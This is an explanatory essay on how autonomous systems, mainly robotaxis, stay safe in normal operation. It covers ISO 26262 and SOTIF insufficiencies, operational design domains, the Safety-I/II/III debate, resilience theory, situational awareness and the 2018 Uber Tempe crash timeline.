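# How autonomous systems stay safe in normal operation: situational awareness, adaptation and resilience

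## How a system with no fault can cause harm

A robotaxi can drive at speed into a closed freeway lane while its sensors, computer and brakes all work as built. Seven driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered such lanes near San Francisco in May 2026. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists no broken part. The software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Engineers call a broken or wrongly built part a fault. This problem looks more like an insufficiency, which means that the system worked as designed but the design was inadequate for the situation.

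Operational safety means keeping risk acceptable during use, including when no component has failed. It matters most for autonomous systems, which run without a human in control: driverless cars, drones, some factory robots and, more recently, software agents that carry out tasks on computers. Older safety engineering dealt mainly with things that break, and did so very well. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of flying every day. But a driverless car has to work out what a row of orange cones means, and an airliner's flight computer has no such task.

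### Harm, hazard, risk, fault, failure

The car industry takes its safety definitions from ISO 26262, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for vehicle electronics. Harm is physical injury or damage to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car moving fast through a lane where a road crew is working. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can pose similar risks. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and society decides what is unreasonable.

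Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that these definitions are too narrow for cars with no driver. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Often a car had met something it could not handle, stopped to be safe, and blocked the way, without crashing or moving dangerously. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents hurt someone, but delaying a fire engine puts the people waiting for it at risk. UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, defines loss more broadly to include harm to property, animals and the environment.

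*Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, by the engineering firm eInfochips, restates the ISO 26262 definitions of fault and failure. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, and a failure is the end of that element's intended behaviour. For example, a microcontroller pin shorted to ground is a fault, and it leads to a failure if the brake controller then stops responding.

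### Functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is protection against harm caused by faults in hardware or software. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), divides failures into random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake present in every copy of the software.

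A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means protection against harm caused by a fault-free system whose abilities fall short of the situation. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for ways the electronics could depart from it, as ISO explains in the introduction to *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). This assumption works well enough for an airbag, but a second standard is needed for functions that build their own picture of the road from cameras and radar, because that picture can be wrong even when the system has no fault.

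ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives the example of a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology. Koopman and Widen point out that not every radar pulse produces a return, and that every sensor has a finite range and cannot detect what is hidden behind some objects. Either weakness can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun or an odd-looking vehicle, makes it cause hazardous behaviour.

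The weakness can lie in a system's decision about when to move rather than in its perception. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing but could set off again before the lights were off.

The boundary between the two standards is a little blurry. ISO acknowledges that one could read an insufficiency as a systematic fault, and Waymo's account of the closed lanes does not rule out an ordinary coding error. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A spare computer can take over from one that has failed, but a spare running the same software would have driven between the same cones.

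### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

SOTIF work sorts driving scenarios by two properties: whether the system behaves safely in them, and whether its developers know about them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes on a dry, clear road, and the robotaxi slows in good time, as in thousands of tests. | A fast road is flooded. The robotaxi detects the water and slows, but may not stop. |
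| **Unknown** | A mattress lies in the lane. Nobody tested for mattresses, but the robotaxi steers round it as it would any obstacle. | A long bus bends in the middle. The robotaxi tracks the front half, ignores the back half and hits it. |

The flood example comes from a May 2026 recall, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and the bus example comes from a real crash that Koopman and Widen describe. The bus example is in the unknown row because the scenario was presumably unknown before the crash. Any example of an unknown scenario has to be historical or invented, since a scenario that someone can name is no longer unknown.

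*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes two steps by which developers try to eliminate unsafe scenarios. Hazard identification turns an unknown unsafe scenario into a known unsafe one, and mitigation then makes it safe. Mitigation can fail without anyone noticing for a while. For example, Waymo updated its software for closed lanes in June 2026, but in November California barred its cars from freeways over what the state called "recurring incursions", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

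It is tempting to read the grid as a map of risk, but the size of each cell stands for a number of scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses this point. One common unsafe scenario can outweigh a thousand that almost never occur. For known scenarios, developers have to evaluate the risk explicitly. For unknown ones they need statistical evidence, from long test drives for instance, that whatever they have missed is rare or mild enough. In rough form, the rate of harm from one scenario is:

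rate of harm = rate of the scenario × P(trigger, given the scenario) × P(harm, given both)

The middle term has to be conditional on the scenario. Suppose low sun dazzles a robotaxi's camera in 2 percent of all driving hours, but in 15 percent of the hours the car spends heading west in the evening rush. An engineer who uses the 2 percent figure for those westbound hours understates the risk by a factor of 7.5.

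### The operational design domain

Developers can't examine every road and every kind of weather, so they limit the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. These conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, are called its operational design domain (ODD). Sometimes developers can also control them. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for decades, and McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, attribute much of the ease of such systems to barriers that keep people off the tracks and signals that govern every train, which city streets lack.

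Restricting the conditions in which a system operates is often the quickest way to address an insufficiency. By April 20, 2026, well before it had a permanent fix for flooded roads, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Such limits reduce availability, and a taxi service is much less useful if it stops whenever it rains hard.

A defined domain protects people only if someone enforces it. Pilots have traditionally done this for aircraft by declining to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle with no human aboard has to do it itself, by refusing a trip that would leave the domain and responding acceptably if the domain changes during a trip. McDermid and colleagues, who use the broader term "operational domain model" for machines of all kinds, make operation outside the domain a separate phase of their safety process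 because they consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside.

### Why a learned component has no full specification

The requirement that a car must brake for pedestrians, for example, is only partly easy to specify. Given an obstacle at a certain distance and speed, the controller must command a certain deceleration within a certain number of milliseconds, and a tester can check each clause. But nobody can write down which of all possible camera images contain a pedestrian, so engineers use machine learning. They collect many labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels.

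The labelled images then serve as the specification, since there is no explicit statement of correctness apart from the training data (Dietterich, 2025, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*). A team can still set partial requirements, such as detecting 99.9 percent of adults within 50 metres in daylight. But someone then has to say what counts as an adult in daylight, and the only practical way is with more examples.

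Some of this difficulty would remain with hand-written software. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, trace it to the "open context", an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to say what the system should do in every case, which leaves a gap between what people intend and what they specify. They conclude that traditional safety engineering does not apply to learning systems in such environments, because it relies on a human to fall back on, testable deterministic behaviour, well-defined surroundings and complete specifications before use. McDermid and colleagues argue instead that established methods still hold but need supplementing. They are surely right about the wiring of the brakes, but most of the safety assurance for the network that detects pedestrians has to come from the supplementary methods.

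Statistics offers a partial substitute for a specification. Suppose testers draw *n* fresh images at random from the same distribution as the training data, and the network gets a fraction *e* of them wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that its true error rate on that distribution is no higher than:

*e* + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

With 100,000 images, 100 mistakes and δ set at 1 percent, the ceiling on the error rate is 0.1 + 0.48, or about 0.6 percent. This guarantee applies only to images drawn from the same distribution. Suppose that all 100 mistakes are pictures of coned-off lanes, that such pictures make up 0.1 percent of the distribution, and that the network gets every one of them wrong. On a night when a fifth of the camera's images show coned-off lanes, the error rate is 20 percent, more than thirty times the ceiling.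 The theorem still holds, because it does not cover this different mix of images. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Dietterich notes that the error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on a region that the training data covered poorly.

Better data collection helps. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that alters the movements of nearby vehicles in simulation to make a driving system perform as badly as possible. This raised collisions by 376 percent. Retraining on the hard cases reduced them, though nowhere near to zero. The National Academies committee doubts that learning alone can make failures rare enough. It compares the 5 percent error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect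 of critical subsystems. The first rate is at least fifty million times the second, but the comparison is loose because one misread image is not a crash and a car captures many images of the same pedestrian. The extra images help less than their number suggests, however, because a network that does not recognise a coned-off lane in one frame will probably not recognise it in the next.

### What counts as normal operation

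Normal operation includes routine use and rare but legitimate situations, such as a fire engine crossing on red with its siren on. It also includes gradual change. Road layouts alter, new kinds of vehicle appear, and a domain that the designers once described accurately may later stop matching that description. Foreseeable misuse, which is within the scope of ISO 21448, is also part of normal operation, such as when a driver stops paying attention or thinks the automation is on when it is off.

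ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, does not cover cybersecurity threats. A different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, deals with those. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate abuse, and its 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who fixes a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for a real one. In practice the distinction depends on intent. A sticker designed to make a stop sign unreadable to a camera is an attack, while a stop sign that has faded in the sun is an ordinary part of driving, even if the network makes the same mistake on both.

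### A loop for staying safe in use

McDermid and colleagues model an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Keeping the system safe in use means adding checks to that cycle. A robotaxi approaching a line of cones has to understand what the objects are, that they close the lane, and that workers may be behind them. It also has to judge how reliable its perception is, since spray or darkness may be hiding half the cones. It then estimates the risk of carrying on compared with slowing down, and keeps its next action within limits that leave a margin for error in the estimate. If the road ahead goes beyond what it was designed for, it has to adapt, perhaps by changing lane or stopping where it does not block a fire engine. Afterwards, the fleet's operators have to learn from the encounter and change the software, the maps or the operating domain before another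 car reaches the cones.

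## The shift from preventing failures to keeping operation safe

Accident investigators usually trace a crash or an overdose back to its cause, and engineers then remove the cause or add a barrier against it. For instance, hospital staff can connect a feeding tube to the wrong line, so manufacturers can make feeding tube connectors that do not fit other lines. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) call this pattern "find and fix" in their white paper on health care, *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. It suits systems that can be divided into components that each either work or fail. But the robotaxis that drove into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco had no broken components, and a fix for one layout of cones may not work for another.

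It can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet averages one serious crash a year, then has none in the year after a software change. If crashes happen independently and the change did nothing, the chance of a year without a serious crash is still e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. A company that learns only from accidents will learn slowly, and people will be hurt in the meantime.

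### Learning from what goes right

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, named the older approach Safety-I. It aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, while his alternative, Safety-II, aims for as many things as possible to go right. The two aims lead investigators to study different events. Hollnagel and his co-authors point out that if one operation in 10,000 fails, 9,999 succeed, and finding and fixing the causes of failures leaves all of those successes unstudied.

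Hollnagel and colleagues study successes because, they argue, good and bad outcomes both come from the adjustments people make at work. Managers write procedures for work as they imagine it, but staff face missing equipment, conflicting goals and too little time, so they adjust. A doctor who read and applied all fifty or more pages of a guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Most of these adjustments turn out well, but a few combine to produce bad outcomes. A hospital that forbids adjustment to prevent the bad outcomes will lose many of the good ones too. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore advise investigators to choose events by how often they happen rather than how severe they are, since small, frequent events are easier to understand and change.

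The idea carries over to machines fairly well. Suppose a robotaxi brakes late at roadworks once in every 100 encounters, and one late stop in 100 ends in a crash. An engineer who studies only crashes then has one case to learn from in every 10,000 encounters. Searching the 9,999 encounters that ended without a crash would reveal 99 more late stops, but only if the engineer knows to look for late braking.

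### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from that question in *Safety-III* (2026). She defines safety as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. Engineers make a system safe by keeping it out of hazardous states, meaning those that can lead to such a loss. Braking late at roadworks is hazardous in this sense even if nobody gets hurt.

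Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Controllers, which may be people, software or organisations, use feedback about the system's state to keep it within set limits. After an accident, investigators ask why the controls did not prevent it. They may find that every component worked as intended but the interactions between components were unsafe.

She describes a real hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. In a traditional analysis, the nurse's omission would be the root cause. But the type of surgery was new to the hospital, and nobody had told the nurse that it required the drug. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not specify who was responsible for it, and everyone assumed that somebody else was giving it. Investigators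 worked this out only after the third such incident. Disciplining the nurse would have left these gaps in place.

Dietterich, who applies Leveson's view to machine learning, lists the disturbances that the controllers must detect and compensate for. Some are novelties in the environment, such as an object the system has never encountered. Others arise inside the organisation, such as budget cuts and staff reductions. Systems tend to move towards the edge of safety under such pressures. This tendency is related to practical drift, in which everyday practice gradually departs from the written rules. Several controllers work on a driverless car at once. A safety monitor on board may react within a fraction of a second, engineers update the software over days or weeks, and regulators may take years to change a rule.

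### What resilience means

Leveson wants designers to build safety in from the start. *Safe by design* (Surfing Complexity, 2020), a blog post comparing her work with that of other researchers, explains that on this view accidents are always attributable to design error. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, expects much less of design. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), he argues that no plan or procedure can cover everything, because resources are finite and the world keeps changing. Systems succeed partly because responsible people make up for the design's shortcomings.

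A resilient system is, in Woods's phrase, "poised to adapt". Its capacity to adapt has to exist before a surprise arrives, and includes recognising when the usual plan no longer fits and having another course of action available. The system does not have to change constantly. Woods's example is space shuttle mission control, whose staff became skilled at handling anomalies while expecting the next one to differ from any they had practised for.

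Brittleness, the opposite of resilience, is a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, proposes watching for it by measuring saturation, or how much of a system's capacity to respond is already in use. Suppose 20 remote operators support a robotaxi fleet and 12 are busy on a normal evening. A power cut then puts out the traffic lights, and 50 cars need help at once. Only eight operators are free, so 42 cars must wait, perhaps some in the middle of junctions. The fleet's average response time before the power cut would not have revealed this risk. Woods also cites work by Carlson and Doyle showing that optimising a complex system makes it robust to the disturbances its designers planned for but fragile to others.

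For people who build machines, a definition of resilience has to include something to design towards. Mario Trapp, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, supplies one. Trapp (2025), in *Resilience Revisited*, defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". One way to write this down is:

choose the action *a* with the highest expected usefulness, subject to risk(*a*, *c*) ≤ the acceptable limit, for every context *c* that the system cannot rule out

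The system chooses the most useful action among those that are safe enough. A robotaxi that parked whenever it rained would meet the safety constraint but would not be very useful. If a robotaxi cannot tell whether the road ahead is icy, it has to choose a speed that would be safe enough on ice. Better information would let it rule out ice and drive faster with no loss of safety.

### Within and beyond the design basis

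A system's design basis is the set of events that its designers undertook to handle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) use this concept to divide resilience into two types in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. Type 1 is resilience to events within the design basis, and engineers often achieve it by familiar means such as backup components and fault tolerance. Type 2 is resilience to events beyond the design basis, which they call "a more formidable challenge".

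Events beyond the design basis include those that nobody thought of and those that designers knew about but dismissed as too unlikely. A scenario can therefore be known, in the language of ISO 21448, even though the system has no means of handling it. A company can reconsider a dismissed event at little cost, but it can prepare for unknown events only with general-purpose reserves, such as longer following distances, spare staff and a safe way to stop.

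This division differs from the one between preparing in advance and reacting during use. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) calls these "resilience by design" and "resilience by reaction". A monitor that restarts a crashed computer reacts during use, but it provides Type 1 resilience because its designers planned for the crash.

Leveson accepts that resilience to unforeseen events will always have limits, but she argues that design determines many of them. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the 2011 tsunami flooded a basement that housed essential electrical equipment. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but their adaptability could not make up for the equipment's location. Without electricity, they had neither working instruments nor the means to act.

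Bloomfield and colleagues write that the response to a failure depends on what has to keep operating. A car with a critical failure can usually protect its occupants by stopping at the roadside. The transport service also has to send another vehicle, recover the broken one and warn everyone affected, so their report recommends setting resilience requirements for the whole service first, then for each vehicle. When its contributors modelled an imaginary parcel-delivery service this way, they found that their first specification lacked several important functions.

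### The dispute over Safety-II

Leveson, a persistent critic of Safety-II, argues at length in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, has never been the prevailing approach in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak, and aircraft engineers analyse hazards before an aircraft flies. In the car industry, ISO 21448 also supports her argument, since it has developers look for unsafe scenarios in advance.

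She is right about the history, but the criticism applies more to Hollnagel's label than to his description. The white paper calls Safety-I reactive, but also describes it as responding to anything "categorised as an unacceptable risk", which includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

A bigger problem is that "goes right" is vague. Leveson points out that a chemical plant can get something right by meeting its production quota while releasing more toxic waste. The number of recorded successes can therefore increase even as the system becomes less safe. Similarly, a robotaxi company could record an on-time arrival as a success even if the car drove through a coned-off lane on the way.

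Leveson also argues that studying success may not reveal hazards, and may hide them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with a change in how operators used it, led to a massive overdose. People who skip a safety step and suffer no harm tend to conclude that the step was unnecessary. The probabilities support her argument. A procedure that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 99 percent chance of getting through its first 100 without a failure. One that fails once in 200 uses is fifty times as dangerous but still has a 61 percent chance, so observers can hardly tell the two apart after 100 uses without a failure.

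In Dietterich's example, a car has to keep at least two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car's records show that it kept the required distance. An engineer studying this success would learn the wrong lesson unless they asked what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) raises a different concern by quoting a description of resilience engineering, the field Hollnagel and Woods helped to found, as being about "operating as close as possible to the boundaries of failure". Operating this way would contradict defence in depth, the long-established principle of placing several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. However, the description does not fit Woods's views well, because he wants organisations to keep capacity in reserve so that they do not reach those boundaries unprepared.

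The white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues predates these criticisms but partly answers them. They want to combine the two approaches, and they accept that most adverse events are simple enough for find-and-fix. They also tell investigators to stay alert to possible failures. However, these points do not make the meaning of "goes right" more precise.

Woods has a better answer to the problem of learning from success, although he did not write it as a reply to Leveson. He recommends studying surprises that people caught, a small and unusual subset of successes. In each case something was going wrong and somebody noticed in time, so there is both a hazard and a remedy to find. Companies that run large websites already do this by reviewing outages and near-outages, without assigning blame, to find the skills and tools that stopped the problem from spreading.

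Both sides argue more confidently than their evidence supports. Woods relies mainly on case studies of hospitals, military units and internet companies. Leveson credits system safety engineering with the very low accident rates of airlines, but airlines differ from hospitals in many other ways. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) notes that the literature on all of these approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree. This is a weakness in Hollnagel's advice to choose events by frequency. A robotaxi that often stops a metre past the line may deserve less attention than one that failed once to detect a child.

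For autonomous vehicles, Leveson's and Hollnagel's approaches are easier to reconcile than either author suggests. Engineers can first define hazardous states, as Leveson requires, and then search the records of ordinary trips for them, as Hollnagel recommends. This search takes relatively little effort because a fleet records far more about its ordinary trips than a hospital does about its ordinary shifts.

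### Can anyone certify a system that adapts?

A system that changes its behaviour is harder to test than one with fixed behaviour. If a car can adjust ten settings, each with three levels, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations, and the results of testing one may not apply to the others. If the car also learns during use, testers cannot list all its possible configurations.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of US workshops, adds that a system that learns may learn something unsafe or become too complex to analyse. Adaptation can also make a failure harder to trace to its cause, because the system may no longer do the same thing every time it is in the same state. The report concludes that assurance depends on context and cannot be given once and for all.

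Hollnagel's account is little help to an inspector here. His examples are of doctors and nurses adapting, and society certifies them through training, examinations and licences without trying to test everything they might do. Woods's measure of saturation is useful to a manager, but it does not establish how much spare capacity is enough. Leveson's safety limits are more helpful to an inspector because they apply however the system adapts. An inspector can check whether a car ever follows another vehicle too closely without approving each way it chooses its speed. But it is still difficult to prove that an adaptive controller will always respect such a limit.

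Trapp answers the objection best, because his architecture keeps most of the adaptation out of the part that needs the strictest certification. It has two components. The safety-player is responsible only for safety and intervenes as a last line of defence. The counter-player is designed to make the ride as useful as possible without the safety-player ever having to intervene. It can use AI predictions and cloud data because it is outside the safety-critical path. The safety-player sends it an alertness value between 0 and 1, so that it can change its plans before an intervention becomes necessary.

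The benefit shows up in a braking example. The distance that a car needs to stop, leaving out reaction time, is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. Trapp compares braking distances of 24.1 and 9.6 metres. These match a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but tolerable, and at 10, which is about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. A monitor designed with comfort in mind has to intervene at the longer distance. One concerned only with safety can wait until the shorter one, and the counter-player can use the 14.5 metres in between to work out whether the pedestrian ahead is really going to step into the road.

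This answer has limits. The safety-player has to detect the pedestrian, which probably requires a learned component with no full specification. It also has to determine whether the road is dry, because 9.6 metres is far from enough on ice. It protects only against hazards that its designers included, so it provides Type 1 resilience but little Type 2. Trapp presents an architecture, with no accident record to show how well it works in traffic.

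### When the adapting party is a machine

Most of this theory is about organisations of people, and Hollnagel and colleagues exempt technology from their main argument. They accept that a technical component either works or fails, and that machines can operate autonomously as long as their environment is completely specified and contains no unexpected variability. People have to handle whatever variability remains. A city street does not meet these conditions, and a robotaxi has no driver to handle the variability. It can also work as designed and still do the wrong thing, so the division into working and failing does not hold for the machine either.

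Woods calls the ability to catch surprises "fundamentally human". In the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he complains that developers have played down the brittleness of autonomous systems by promising that the next advance in AI would fix it. AI has since become much better at unfamiliar problems, and a claim that machines can never adapt would be hard to defend today. But Waymo's cars were still driving into closed lanes months after the company updated its software to handle them, so the complaint still has some force.

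The theory needs several changes before it can apply to a machine. Designers have to state in advance what the machine may change and what it must leave alone. A nurse who departs from a procedure already knows that the patient's survival matters more than following it, whereas a machine has only the objectives and limits that engineers wrote down or that it learned in training. Dietterich asks which repairs an AI system could safely make to itself. He suggests that it might add a newly discovered hazard to its route planner or prepare data for retraining. Redesigning the whole system is a much larger step. Today, people do all the work of detecting problems and compensating for them.

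Adaptation by a fleet also carries the risk that one bad adjustment can cause a thousand similar errors before anyone intervenes, because a thousand cars running the same software will tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. People who adapt mostly avoid this risk. Two nurses who improvise will often do so differently, and one may notice the other's mistake. Fleet operators therefore have reason to try out a change on a few vehicles first, and to record which version each car was running and what it detected when it changed its behaviour.

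The remote operators, engineers and managers who work with the machine are part of the system. They still adapt, and the original theories apply to them almost unchanged. A company that buys an adaptable car can still be brittle if it has too few operators or ignores their reports.

Leveson sets three conditions for a controller to be resilient. It must be able to detect that a hazardous state, or something leading to one, has occurred, a condition she explicitly applies to software as well as people. It must also get accurate information early enough to use it, and have some action available that would help. Designers meet these conditions for human operators with displays, alarms and override switches. A driverless car needs sensors, software that interprets the readings, and brakes or steering that can still make a difference. A driver in thick fog usually knows that she cannot see, but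 a neural network can produce a confident answer from a fogged image just as it does from a clear one, unless engineers give the car a way to tell the difference.

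## How a machine forms a picture of its situation

A driver approaching roadworks has to notice the cones, realise that they close her lane, and expect the van beside her to keep moving. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defined these three levels of situational awareness in a 1995 paper in *Human Factors*. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, describes them as perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending their meaning, and projecting how they are likely to change. The concept came mainly from aviation accident investigations, but it applies to anyone who must keep an accurate picture of a changing environment.

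The levels make it easier to locate an error. A driver who misses the cones in heavy rain has made an error of perception. One who sees every cone but thinks they close a different lane has misunderstood the scene, and one who wrongly expects the van to give way has made an error of projection.

The levels also apply to machines because they describe the information a safe decision requires, whether or not the machine is aware in the human sense. AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it.

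### From sensor readings to predicted paths

Engineers have traditionally divided a driverless car's software into modules that run in sequence. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes four of them. Perception finds objects in the readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Comprehension, Endsley's middle level, has no module of its own in this scheme and is spread across the perception software, the map and the planner's traffic rules.

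| Level | Inputs | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceiving** (detection and tracking) | Sensor readings and each object's earlier positions | A list of objects with their type, position and speed | A road worker in a bright vest goes on the list as a traffic barrel. |
| **Understanding** (interpreting the scene) | The object list, a detailed map and traffic rules | Which lanes are open, which signals apply and who has priority | The software treats a row of cones as separate obstacles, with an open lane behind them. |
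| **Projecting** (prediction) | The object list, recent movements and the interpreted scene | Likely paths for each road user over the next few seconds | The software predicts that a worker facing away from the road will stay where he is. |

An error at one level becomes an input to the next. If the tracker labels a worker as a barrel, the interpreted scene contains no worker, the prediction software forecasts no movement for the barrel, and the planner sets a path half a metre from it. Every module after the tracker works correctly on the information it received.

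Tracking means linking detections of the same object over time, and prediction depends on it heavily. Radar can measure directly how fast an object is approaching, but someone walking across the road moves mostly sideways, so the software has to calculate her speed from successive positions. If it measures two positions a time Δ*t* apart, each with a typical error σ, the typical error in the speed is:

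√2 × σ / Δ*t*

Suppose software estimates a person's speed from two position measurements, each off by about 10 centimetres. If the measurements are a tenth of a second apart, the speed is uncertain by 1.4 metres per second. This is roughly walking pace, so the software can't distinguish walking from standing still. If the measurements are a second apart, the uncertainty falls to 0.14 metres per second. When the software uses these speeds to predict the person's position three seconds ahead, the first prediction could be off by more than four metres, which is wider than a traffic lane, and the second by less than half a metre.

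When software has tracked an object only briefly, it can partly make up for the short history by assuming a goal for the object. For example, a car in a traffic lane will probably follow the lane. But the right goal depends on the type of object, so software that mislabels an object can predict the wrong path with high confidence.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a perception error leading to a planning error. A robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had already hit. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner then pulled over instead of staying still. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car.

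*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each module pass on its output along with how uncertain that output is. A planner that received "barrel, but possibly a person" could leave more room. This helps only if the perception software's confidence estimates are reliable.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, streetlit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

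The timeline below shows what the software recorded, as reconstructed by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
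| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and so treated it as stationary. It could assign an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. The predictions therefore kept switching between a woman standing still and a woman moving in the same direction as the traffic, while she was walking across it.

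The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to rely on her observed speed and keep classifying her as a pedestrian.

Even without a correct label, a tracker that kept her past positions would have shown an object moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane. The main error was making the position history depend on the label.

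This error used up the time in which the car could have stopped. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 metres away when the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

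The software then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to deal with real emergencies. By the end of that second, braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Police calculated that the Volvo could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have narrowly avoided the crash, and would otherwise have made the impact much slower.

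The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its weak oversight of operators. Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

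Jaywalking was a known scenario. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber trained operators on a closed course to watch for jaywalkers. But the software was not designed to account for them. ISO 21448 calls this kind of gap in a fault-free system an insufficiency of specification.

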